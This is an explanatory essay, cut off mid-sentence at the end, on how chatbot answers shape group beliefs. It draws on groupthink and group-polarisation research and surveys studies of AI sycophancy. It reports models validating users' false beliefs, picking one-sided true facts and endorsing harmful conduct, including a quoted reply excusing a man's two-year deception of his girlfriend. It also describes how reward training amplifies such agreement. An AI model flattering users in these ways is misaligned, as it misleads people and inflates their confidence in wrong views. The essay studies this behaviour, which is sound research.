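# How AI outputs affect group beliefs: polarisation, groupthink and dissent

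## What do polarisation, groupthink and shared error mean?

People now commonly get information from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. In February 2026, 42% of US adults used chatbots to search for information, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists now study whether the chatbots' answers push a group's beliefs further in the direction they already lean or lead its members to reconsider and disagree. Most of the vocabulary comes from older research on human groups, and some of the terms sound alike but mean different things.

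### Four people on one scale

Suppose four people disagree about whether a congestion charge will hurt or help city-centre shops. Each rates the effect from −3 (great harm) to +3 (great benefit), and their initial ratings are −2, −1, +1 and +2. The two pessimists average −1.5 and the two optimists +1.5, so the camps are 3 points apart. *Ideological polarisation* is this distance between the positions of opposing camps on an issue. The four then talk, or each asks a chatbot. The table shows three possible outcomes, and its last column is based on a true answer of −1, a slight harm.

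| | Positions | Gap between camps | Average of all four | Average person's distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2, −1, +1, +2 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Polarisation | −3, −2, +2, +3 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Convergence | −1, −0.5, +0.5, +1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Homogenisation | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 0 | +1 | 2 |

In studies of AI, *convergence* means that people who began on opposite sides end up closer together than they would have without AI, and *divergence* means that they end up further apart. The comparison with no AI is needed because people also change their minds after a search or a chat with a neighbour. *Homogenisation* is a fall in the number and variety of views that people hold or express across a population. The bottom row shows the smallest gap between the camps, but all four people in it are now wrong by 2 points in the same direction.

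That is a shared error, and averaging does not reduce it. People in the polarised row are further from the truth on average than people in the bottom row (2.5 points against 2), but their mistakes partly cancel, so the average of their four answers misses by only 1 point. In the bottom row nothing cancels, and the average misses by the full 2 points. *Error correlation* is the degree to which different judges, human or machine, are wrong about the same questions in the same direction. Agreement alone does not prove error correlation, because if the true answer had been +1, the same four people would all have been right.

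The table also has no column for *affective polarisation*, which is dislike of and hostility towards people in the opposing camp, however far apart the two sides are on the issues. The four could come to loathe one another without changing their positions, or remain friends even as their views moved apart.

A single measure of polarisation can mislead, even when it covers only people's positions, because two respectable measures can give opposite results for the same society. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) simulated 991 societies of 100 AI agents each and scored the agents' opinions from −3 to +3. Societies with more varied personalities had a wider spread of opinion but less separation into closed camps. The uniform societies, which Bin Tareaf calls "consensual echo chambers", had a narrow spread and little contact between agents who differed. The agents were programs,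 so the result is only weak evidence of how people behave.

### How groups went wrong before AI

The psychologist Irving Janis, in *Groupthink*, an essay from 1971, tried to explain how clever advisers come to approve terrible plans. One of his main cases was the Bay of Pigs, the failed US-sponsored landing of Cuban exiles in 1961. In a close-knit group under stress, he argued, the wish to agree can crowd out any realistic look at the alternatives. He listed eight symptoms:

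- an illusion of invulnerability;
- rationalisations that explain warnings away;
- unquestioning belief in the group's own morality;
- stereotypes of the enemy;
- pressure on doubters;
- self-censorship;
- an illusion of unanimity;
- "mindguards", members who shield the group from unwelcome information.

Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, experienced several of these at once. He objected strongly to the Bay of Pigs invasion in a memorandum but asked only a few timid questions in the meetings. Robert Kennedy took him aside at a party and told him not to push it further. At the crucial meeting, the President asked the others for their votes but skipped Schlesinger, the only person there who he knew had serious misgivings.

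*Groupthink* is premature agreement in a group whose members hold back doubts for the sake of consensus. Observers cannot detect it from final stated positions alone, because four people who reach +1 after an honest argument look the same as four people who say +1 while two of them privately still think −1.

Janis's evidence is thin for such a famous theory. He worked backwards from decisions he already knew had failed. Later documents and memoirs suggest that Kennedy and Johnson weighed their options largely by the political damage they might suffer, and that the wish to keep the group together mattered less than Janis thought. In *Groupthink*, a critical look back at the theory, Aldag (2022) finds at least four meanings of the word. One is circular because it defines groupthink as whatever happens in a group before a bad decision. He also describes a 2000 experiment in which Won-Woo Park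 tested 23 of the model's predictions. The results supported two and went significantly in the opposite direction for seven. The evidence for the role of cohesion, which Janis thought essential, is also weak. In one study that Aldag cites, more cohesive groups censored themselves less and dissented more.

Some evidence supports Janis. Esser's review *Groupthink* (1998) includes Philip Tetlock's analysis of leaders' public statements, which supported two of three hypotheses drawn from the theory. Leaders in the supposed groupthink cases spoke about policy in simpler terms and praised their own side more, but they were no harsher about their opponents. It seems safest to use "groupthink" only for holding back doubts for the sake of agreement, and to drop the claim that closeness within a group causes it.

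There is good experimental evidence that group pressure can lead people to give wrong answers. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) describes experiments in which Solomon Asch asked people to match lines by length after several confederates had given the same wrong answer. People erred 36.8% of the time under this pressure, compared with less than 1% normally. Errors fell by three-quarters when one other person answered correctly, even against a strong majority, and also fell greatly when people could answer in private. These results are one reason for interest in the *devil's advocate*, a participant whose job is to argue against the view that a group is settling on.

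### Why like-minded people become more extreme

Sunstein writes about a different failure, *group polarisation*, which is the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme version of their shared view after discussing it. For example, the two optimists at +1 and +2 might talk only to each other and end at +2 and +3. If the two pessimists do the same on their side, the result is the polarised row of the table. But a group can also become more extreme when there is no opposing camp, so group polarisation doesn't always widen a gap between camps.

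The effect first appeared in James Stoner's experiments on risk. Male graduate students of management judged how much risk to accept in twelve problems, such as whether a man with a secure job should join a new company with an uncertain future. They answered alone, agreed on an answer as a group and then answered privately again. In 12 of the 13 groups, the joint decisions leaned towards more risk than the median member had accepted beforehand. In private, 39% had moved towards risk, 16% towards caution, and 45% had not moved. Later researchers found that groups that start out cautious become more cautious, so the direction of the shift depends on which way the group leaned at the start.

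Conformity alone cannot explain polarisation, since conformists would move to the group's average and stop there. Sunstein gives two causes. One is that the group draws on a one-sided pool of arguments. People who favour a proposal have mostly thought of reasons for it, but each has thought of different ones. In discussion, everyone hears several new reasons for the proposal and hardly any against it, and it is sensible to be persuaded given the arguments they heard.

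The other mechanism is social comparison. People like to think of themselves as, say, somewhat bolder than average. When they hear the others and discover that they are not, they shift to recover their place. In support, Sunstein cites a finding that learning the others' positions without discussion produces a shift about half as large as discussion does. He admits that this evidence is ambiguous, because the positions may count as information about what is right. The Quillette essay *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) adds corroboration as a third mechanism. People grow surer of a view when others share it, and surer people tend to take stronger positions.

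Not every group polarises. When researchers formed six-person groups from two opposed trios, the members moved towards the centre. They moved most on obscure facts, such as the US population in 1900, and least on familiar controversies such as capital punishment, where presumably everyone had already heard the arguments. The political scientist James Fishkin runs deliberative polls, in which diverse citizens discuss an issue using prepared materials, and his groups do not polarise systematically. Sunstein attributes this to a third party supplying claims from the competing sides, whereas participants in the usual experiment bring all the arguments themselves. A chatbot is also a third party that supplies arguments, so on Sunstein's account its effect should depend heavily on whether it adds reasons the group lacked or more of those it already had.

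### Why groups talk about what everyone knows

Giving a group more information may not be enough, because groups often fail to use what they have. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had the best profile, with eight attractive traits against four each for B and C. In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read a different two of A's eight good traits, along with all four of A's bad ones. Together, the members of these groups still had all the information, and they could have pieced it together by talking.

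Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. In one version, where each member's facts favoured B, private support for B rose from 61% to 75% during discussion.

Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact known to only one person then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all four has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. People also tend to bring up facts that favour the candidate they already prefer, which tilts the discussion further towards their starting preferences.

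In one version, Stasser and Titus split the members' initial support between the two worse options, B and C, expecting the disagreement to bring out A's merits. These groups chose A no more often than the rest. The seven groups with divided information that did choose A each happened to contain at least two members who favoured A from the start.

A *hidden-profile task* is a decision that a group can get right only if its members share facts that each holds alone. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) gave groups of three a task of this kind, asking them to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that everyone had, but only the amount of talk about facts that only one member had affected the quality of the decision. Researchers have recently begun to run such tasks with an AI as *facilitator*, a person or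 model that manages a group's discussion without deciding for it.

### Three biases that AI can feed

*Confirmation bias* means seeking, noticing and trusting evidence that fits what one already believes. A man who is sure his diet works remembers the colleague who lost weight on it and forgets the two who did not. Janis saw the same habit in groups, whose members took an interest in facts that supported their preferred policy and tended to ignore the rest.

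*Automation bias* means relying too much on an automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. A driver who follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign shows this bias, and the result is *overreliance*. Groups may be no safer than individuals. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which groups relied on AI decisions more than individuals did.

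*Sycophancy* is a fault of the model, its tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user. For example, someone proudly shows a chatbot a mediocre business plan, and the chatbot calls it brilliant.

The three can reinforce each other. A user asks a leading question, the model gives the answer the question invited, and the user trusts it because a computer produced it. They can also counteract each other. A person who trusts machines too readily may accept a correction from a chatbot that he would have rejected from a political opponent, though this helps him only if the correction is right.

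### How AI reaches a group's beliefs

The most familiar way for AI outputs to reach a group is through private conversation. Someone asks a chatbot about a tax proposal and repeats the answer at dinner, and it becomes part of what the family knows. Opinions differ on the effect. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) argues that chatbots may counteract social media, because they answer the question they are asked and draw on better sources than a feed built to hold attention. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect.

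AI can also contribute to what people write to one another. A model may suggest a politer reply in a political argument or draft a whole post, and the reader may never know. This affects what people think others believe, which matters a good deal if social comparison partly explains polarisation.

In other cases the AI takes part in the discussion. Lee and colleagues added an AI to an online chat among four people, three in senior roles and one in a junior role, and had it post counterarguments after about every eight messages. An AI can also summarise for the group or assign turns to speak.

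The last route requires no contact between people. If millions put similar questions to the same few models, they may pick up similar answers and similar mistakes. This can happen even if they never open a chatbot. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49% use chatbots, so at least a tenth of adults see AI answers only in those summaries.

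For all these routes, it matters which model people used. A *default model* is a chatbot as the public gets it. Lee and colleagues instead used an AI they had built to disagree. An experiment with such a model can show what AI is able to do in a discussion, but not how everyday products are affecting discussions now.

### Why a change in individuals is not yet a change in a group

An experiment may find that talking to a chatbot moved the average participant by 1 point. To tell how this affected polarisation, a researcher also has to know where people started and which way each of them moved. If each of the four people on the scale moves 1 point outwards, the gap between the camps grows from 3 to 5. If each moves 1 point towards the middle, it shrinks to 1. If each moves 1 point upwards, they end at −1, 0, +2 and +3, and the gap is still 3. The same problem applies to Kotran's argument, because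 better answers for each user would moderate a public only if they drew the opposing sides closer together.

Four colleagues who each learn a different useful fact from a chatbot may never mention those facts when they meet, for the reasons Stasser and Titus found. If the chatbot gives all four the same fact, Stasser and Titus's model implies that this shared information will take up a disproportionate share of the conversation. Information that helped each person individually could therefore go unused in the meeting, or crowd out what someone knew from experience.

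In the homogenised row of the table, individuals are on average half a point closer to the truth than in the polarised row, but the group's average is a full point further from it. A study that scored only individuals would therefore show an improvement from polarised to homogenised.

After four people have argued with one another, their responses are no longer statistically independent. Stasser and Titus therefore averaged the members' recall scores within each group before testing for differences. The same issue applies to Lee and colleagues' study, which had 48 participants but only 12 groups.

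## How does a chatbot that agrees with its user strengthen a belief?

Suppose one of the pessimists about the congestion charge asks a chatbot, "Why do congestion charges kill off city-centre shops?" She takes the harm for granted, and the chatbot accepts her assumption and gives three reasons: deliveries cost more, drivers go to retail parks instead, and small shops have no margin to absorb the loss. All three may be sound. She becomes more confident in her belief because a well-informed source seems to have confirmed it. If she had asked why the charges help shops, the same chatbot would probably have given her three reasons for that.

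A numerical example shows her mistake. Suppose she starts out 60% sure that the charge does harm, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and is 1.5 times as likely to come across a reason of this kind if she is right as if she is wrong. Three independent reasons would then multiply her odds by 1.5 three times, to about 5 to 1, or 84%. That confidence would be justified if the chatbot had picked its reasons without regard to her question. But if it would have found three reasons for harm whether or not the charge does harm, they are not evidence, and she should still be 60% sure.

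People asked leading questions before chatbots existed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes research by Leung and Urminsky on people who search for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects" and don't notice that their wording biases the results. But a search engine can only select from existing pages, whereas a chatbot writes new text to suit the question. An early study, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), found that participants asked more one-sided questions when they searched by talking to a language model than when they used ordinary web search, and this bias grew when the model's answers agreed with their opinion. The study is now mostly of historical interest because its models are long out of date.

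### Why training favours agreement

Companies shape a chatbot's manner late in its training, largely through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Human raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters even slightly favour answers that side with the user, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly for its own sake.

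Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. Roughly, training makes agreement more common when the agreeing answers that the model already gives tend to earn more reward than its corrections. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's false belief earns reward *a*, and every answer that corrects it earns reward *c*. If the model used to agree in a share *p* of its answers, its new share is

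p·e^(βa) / [p·e^(βa) + (1 − p)·e^(βc)]

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high reward. Suppose *a* exceeds *c* by only 0.2 and the model starts out agreeing half the time. With β at 5 it ends up agreeing 73% of the time, and with β at 10, 88%. A model that started at 2% would reach only 5% with β at 5. So a small bias in the ratings can become a large one in behaviour, but mainly on questions where the model could have gone either way.

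The bias towards agreement in human ratings seems to be small. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded answers from three large collections of these ratings. In the collection from Anthropic, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators live in five countries. Raters often, but not always, favoured agreement most where the user was right. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly the other way.

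These figures weaken the popular explanation that models learn to flatter because people reward it. They don't rule it out, because the Meta team did not train any models on the ratings, and a small gap can grow in training. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of sycophancy, and according to Shapira and colleagues, companies have blamed such lapses on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

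AI judges may also contribute to the problem, because developers use them as well as human raters to score answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking criteria for qualities such as supportiveness, and some of the criteria rewarded a response for validating the user's views and penalised it for challenging them. The researchers then trained a small model on the criteria for 20 such qualities. After 1,000 training steps, each quality produced more unwarranted agreement than its opposite, by 2.95 points on average. However, they picked these 20 because they expected this effect. Among randomly chosen qualities, some increased unwarranted agreement and others reduced it.

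Training a model to sound warm can also make it more sycophantic, according to Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. To separate sycophancy from ignorance, they asked a model each question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong answer that the user says they believe, and counted only the extra errors in the second version.

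### Why even a rational user becomes overconfident

Batista and Griffiths argue that even a user without confirmation bias would go wrong. Their imaginary user has seen some data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability, p(h|d₀). She picks one hypothesis, h\*, at random according to these probabilities and tells the chatbot about it.

An unbiased chatbot draws its next example from the real world, regardless of what the user said. She updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the example, and rescaling. After many examples, she gives the highest probability to the hypothesis that best predicts the real world. A sycophantic chatbot draws its example from p(d|h\*), the data expected if her hypothesis were true. She updates in the same way, and her only mistake is to think that the example came from the real world.

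Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that, averaged over many users, the probability of each hypothesis is the same after the new example as before, so the users as a whole have learned nothing. But they also show that each user who keeps receiving examples that fit her hypothesis grows steadily surer of it.

A numerical example helps reconcile the two results. Take 100 users who all think hypothesis A is 60% likely and hypothesis B 40%. Sixty of them mention A to the chatbot and 40 mention B. Suppose an example of type "a" turns up 80% of the time if A is true and 20% if B is true, and the chatbot picks examples as if the hypothesis the user mentioned were true. Then 56 users (48 of the 60 and 8 of the 40) will see an "a" and become 86% sure of A. The other 44 will see the other type and drop to 27%. The average confidence in A is still 60%. As the conversations go on, about 60 users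 become almost certain of A and about 40 of B, regardless of which is true.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated ideal reasoners who started out undecided between a true claim and a false one and then talked to a chatbot for 100 rounds. When all the chatbot's responses were chosen to please the user and could include invented facts, half the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false claim at some point. Even when only a tenth of the responses were sycophantic, significantly more users became that sure of it than with an impartial chatbot.

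Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate but left it above the impartial level, because the chatbot could still choose among the facts. In the simulation, a given fact supports a claim 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% if it is false, so one random fact is modest evidence. A chatbot with ten facts to choose from would find at least one supporting fact 99.99% of the time if the claim were true and 99.4% of the time if it were false. Such a fact is worth almost nothing as evidence, although it is true. (The simulated chatbot had only two facts to choose from in each round.)

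Warning the users also helped, but again only partly. They could detect heavy flattery and stop listening, but when up to half the responses were sycophantic, the chatbot still misled more of them than an impartial one did. Warned users were also worse off with a truthful sycophant than with one that made things up, presumably because selective truth is harder to detect. All these users were simulated, and real people may be more stubborn or more gullible, but the results suggest that checking a chatbot's facts is a poor defence against reinforcement.

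### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their model on people with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason gave people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule. A person who suspected "increasing even numbers" would typically test a sequence that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12. Wason's rule was "increasing numbers", so the sequence fitted that too, and the person had no reason to drop the wrong guess.

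In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot supplied the further examples. The researchers recruited 557 people online, who saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The chatbot then showed a new sequence and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. Each person used one of five versions of the chatbot, all based on GPT-5.1.

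| Version | How it chose the next sequence | People who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Took it from a fixed list of even-number sequences, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Picked one that obeyed the rule but broke the guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Had orders to praise the user, but none about sequences | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Picked one that obeyed the rule and fitted the guess | 8.4% |
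| Default | Had no special orders | 5.9% |

People who used the default version did worst and still became more confident, by 5.4 points on average between the first round and the last. Confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming version, but fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming one and by 56.8 with the random one. The confirming version showed players only sequences that fitted both the rule and their guess, so it could keep them from seeing evidence against a wrong guess without lying to them. Batista and Griffiths think the default version misled people in much the same way.

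The gap between the random and default versions is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the confirming and disconfirming versions, which the researchers had predicted, could be due to chance. The disconfirming version helped much less than random numbers, which is a little surprising. For someone who guesses "goes up by two", it might show 2-8-14, which rules out that guess but not "even numbers going up". A random sequence such as 40-6-18 rules out both. So users may learn less from a source that contradicts whatever they just said than from one that ignores it. The confidence figures are less reliable than the discovery rates because 16.1% of people in the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group.

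Flattery itself may not have misled people. They found the rule twice as often with the version that praised them as with the default one, although the difference may be noise. Batista and Griffiths also acknowledge that the default model may have taken a stated guess as a request for a matching example. This cooperative reading of the game would mislead the user even without any eagerness to please.

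### When the subject is politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the default model, another with a version instructed to validate their view, and a third with a version instructed to question it. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third added Claude and Gemini.

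A validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, according to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025). A disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group and also lowered certainty. These shifts are small, since 2.68% of the length of a scale from −3 to +3 is 0.16 of a point. However, they came from a single short conversation, and the experiment doesn't show whether they fade or build up.

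In the third experiment, the researchers tested the effect of a sycophantic chatbot's validation separately from the effect of its one-sided facts. Some versions gave facts on one side of the issue, and others only validated or disagreed. The validating chatbot left people more extreme than the disagreeable one did, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation explained how much people enjoyed the conversation. Flattery therefore seems to bring users back, while one-sided facts seem to change their opinions. If so, a company could remove the flattery and leave most of the reinforcement in place.

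People regarded the disagreeable chatbot as highly biased and the validating one as unbiased, and when given the choice they preferred to talk to the validating one. This also limited the disagreeable chatbot's success, since it cannot moderate people's views for long if they avoid it.

Default GPT-4o did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would. This is hard to reconcile with the number game, in which the default model behaved like the confirming one. The difference between the tasks may explain the results. Stating a guess in a game invites a matching example, whereas many default models answer a question about gun control with points from both sides. Alternatively, the effect on attitudes may have been too small to detect.

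A more recent experiment, reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), gives further reason for caution. In it, 200 people discussed content moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: default, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic or "objective", meaning instructed to put accuracy before agreement. Opinions changed in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. The version did not affect the average rise in confidence either. However, people lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the default. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed shifts as small as those that Rathje and colleagues measured, and its topics were milder.

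### When the subject is a quarrel

The effects look stronger when people ask about their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. The test cases included posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers other readers had judged to be at fault, so the human approval rate for those posts was zero, and the 49% is presumably a difference in percentage points. The models also endorsed the behaviour in 47% of a separate set of prompts describing harmful or illegal conduct.

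The endorsement often came in sober language. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) quotes a model's reply to a user who had misled their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The reply called this "unconventional" but said it showed "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Some considered ready-made dilemmas, and others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers built a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic chatbot for these conversations. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the sycophantic one endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so this experiment is more informative about everyday products than one with an unusually servile chatbot. After a single interaction with sycophantic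 AI, people were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Their willingness to make amends fell by as much as 28%, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

In the preprint, the researchers also looked for a mechanism and found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. Similarly, the sequences missing from the number game were the informative ones.

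Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, yet they rated both kinds as equally objective. Naveed and Fain found a similar preference. On five-point scales, their participants rated the default version 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, and the objective version 3.76 and 3.73. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the default, so a company may gain nothing by making an already agreeable chatbot more agreeable, and it could lose approval by making it less agreeable. However, Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the cooler tone.

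### How sycophantic are current models?

How often a chatbot agrees with its user depends very much on the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to draw out agreement. They counted a response as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction and the model failed to challenge it. The rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so a single figure for "AI sycophancy" means little. Other tests, which count any agreement with the user's view, give different numbers. On one such test, where 50% would be neutral, Naveed and Fain found that the default GPT-5.4-mini sided with the user 71.7% of the time.

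Newer models are not always less inclined to agree with users. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini from 1 (neutral) to 5 (enthusiastic validation of a false or harmful premise). Without special instructions, the 2.0 models averaged 1.90 and the 2.5 models 2.64. The best 3.0 model only matched the best 2.0 model. Keough worked alone, his main judge was one of the models under test, and the people who checked its scores were himself, three relatives and one other person. The rise and fall is probably real, since it is large and survived several checks, but the exact scores are less reliable.

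Instructions considerably change what a model writes. Keough told the models to put truth before agreement and to challenge false premises, and the average score fell from 2.21 to 1.16. A longer procedure, with separate steps for checking facts and deciding on a stance, worked less well. Naveed and Fain tested their models with a user who kept insisting on a wrong answer. At the end, the default version still had 59.6% of its answers right, compared with 81.9% for the objective version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Without pressure, all of them did about equally well on general-knowledge questions. Stanford University mentions a still simpler remedy, making the model begin its answer with "wait a minute".

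Many products now give the model a profile of the user or extracts from earlier conversations, which can make it agree with the user more. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models, by 6.97 points on average. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile had little effect, so the models were responding to who the user was. The profiles were synthetic and detailed, and real memories are less complete, so the effect in daily use may be smaller.

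### From a surer person to a divided group

These experimenters all measured people individually. Their results imply polarisation between camps only if opposing camps exist and the chatbot pushes them in opposite directions. If everyone who consults it already leans the same way, it can only make that one group more extreme.

Rathje and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so we can use the average rise in extremity to estimate how much the gap between them grew. If the groups are equal in size and nobody changes sides, the gap grows by twice that average. A rise of 2.68 points would therefore widen it by about 5.4 points. But this applies to a chatbot instructed to validate every user, and the default model in the same research had no clear effect.

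Several findings suggest that ordinary models could strengthen the beliefs of both sides in a dispute. Naveed and Fain described 1,591 conflicts from each side. The default model told both parties that they were not at fault in 24.6% of cases, and even the objective version did so in 19.4%. A couple who consulted it separately after a row could each be told that they were not to blame. In politics, researchers including Dana Calacci at Penn State found that a model mirrored a user's views more when it could infer them accurately from the conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that users who signalled little openness to disagreement received unwarranted agreement 34.2% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the most open users. If models treat real users the same way, they are least likely to offer counterarguments to the people who most need them.

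We can mostly only guess what happens when such people then meet. Like-minded colleagues who have each collected different one-sided facts would bring a larger pool of one-sided arguments, which on Sunstein's account should make the group more extreme. But a sycophantic chatbot reinforces whoever is asking, including a lone doubter. Schlesinger might have gone into the Bay of Pigs meetings with more confidence if a chatbot had told him that his memorandum was right. In Asch's experiments, one ally was enough to remove most of the conformity, though none of the evidence here shows that a chatbot can fill that role. A chatbot's agreement could therefore strengthen a consensus or help someone break it, depending on who consults the chatbot and whether they speak up afterwards.

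Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice on average moved people's choices away from their initial leanings, even though the model was measurably sycophantic. Sycophancy therefore does not guarantee that users will move further in the direction they already lean.

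## Do people on opposite sides end up further apart after asking a chatbot?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports an experiment by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann in which a sycophantic chatbot made people's choices converge. They described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that the choices would diverge. That might be expected if a chatbot gives everyone more reasons for what they already think.

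### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 US adults in March 2026. Each made ten decisions, picked at random from 30 that other economists had compiled for an earlier study. They chose, for example, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund, and how strongly to support a law that would raise every household's income by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Seven of the decisions had a correct answer, such as a tax bill. Most of the decisions could affect real payments, so people had a reason to take care.

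Before each decision, people said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to choose straight away, talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talk to a version with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both versions ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The ordinary one had a short prompt meant to make it behave like ChatGPT, so it was close to a default model but wasn't ChatGPT itself.

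The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the person's leaning. (Claude Sonnet 4 did the counting. It agreed with human raters 79% of the time, while the human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time.)

Even so, the two sides moved closer together. Without a chatbot, people who had leaned towards a higher number ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart from those who had leaned towards a lower one, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of choices on a task. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by nearly the same amount. The estimates pointed to convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the evidence was at least moderately strong in only ten. In the one task with similar evidence of divergence, people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee.

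The true effect may be smaller than 0.22. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and in such tasks even random changes of mind tend to reduce the gap, because anyone who switches must move to the other side. When Conlon and Schwardmann measured how sure people were of these three choices instead of the choices themselves, the gap shrank by 0.13. This figure is also fairer to compare with the experts' forecasts, since the survey asked about this measure. Most of the experts got the direction wrong, though the survey had brought up sycophancy before asking for a forecast, which may have led them to expect harm.

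On the seven tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot cut people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the convergence was probably movement towards the truth. We can't tell whether this was also true of the other 23 tasks, such as deciding how much to give a stranger, because they have no correct answer to compare against.

### How slanted advice can narrow a gap

Suppose two people rate their support for a policy at 80 and 20 out of 100, and each moves halfway towards the advice they get. The chatbot's own estimate is 50, but it shifts its answer towards each person's view, telling the first 60 and the second 40. This advice is sycophantic, but it is still less extreme than either person's view, so they move closer together, to 70 and 30.

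If the two people know that chatbots tend to agree with users, they may do better still. The first thinks "it would say 60 to someone like me" and corrects for that, the second does the same, and both infer 50. The table shows these cases and one with a much more sycophantic chatbot.

| Advice | How the two people read it | Where they end up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80 and 20 | 60 |
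| 60 and 40 | At face value | 70 and 30 | 40 |
| 60 and 40 | They discount 10 points of slant and infer 50 | 65 and 35 | 30 |
| 85 and 15 | At face value | 82.5 and 17.5 | 65 |
| 85 and 15 | They discount 10 points and infer 75 and 25 | 77.5 and 22.5 | 55 |

Conlon and Schwardmann give a general rule in their theoretical model. If two people start *D* points apart and each moves a fraction *w* of the way towards what they infer from the advice, the gap changes by

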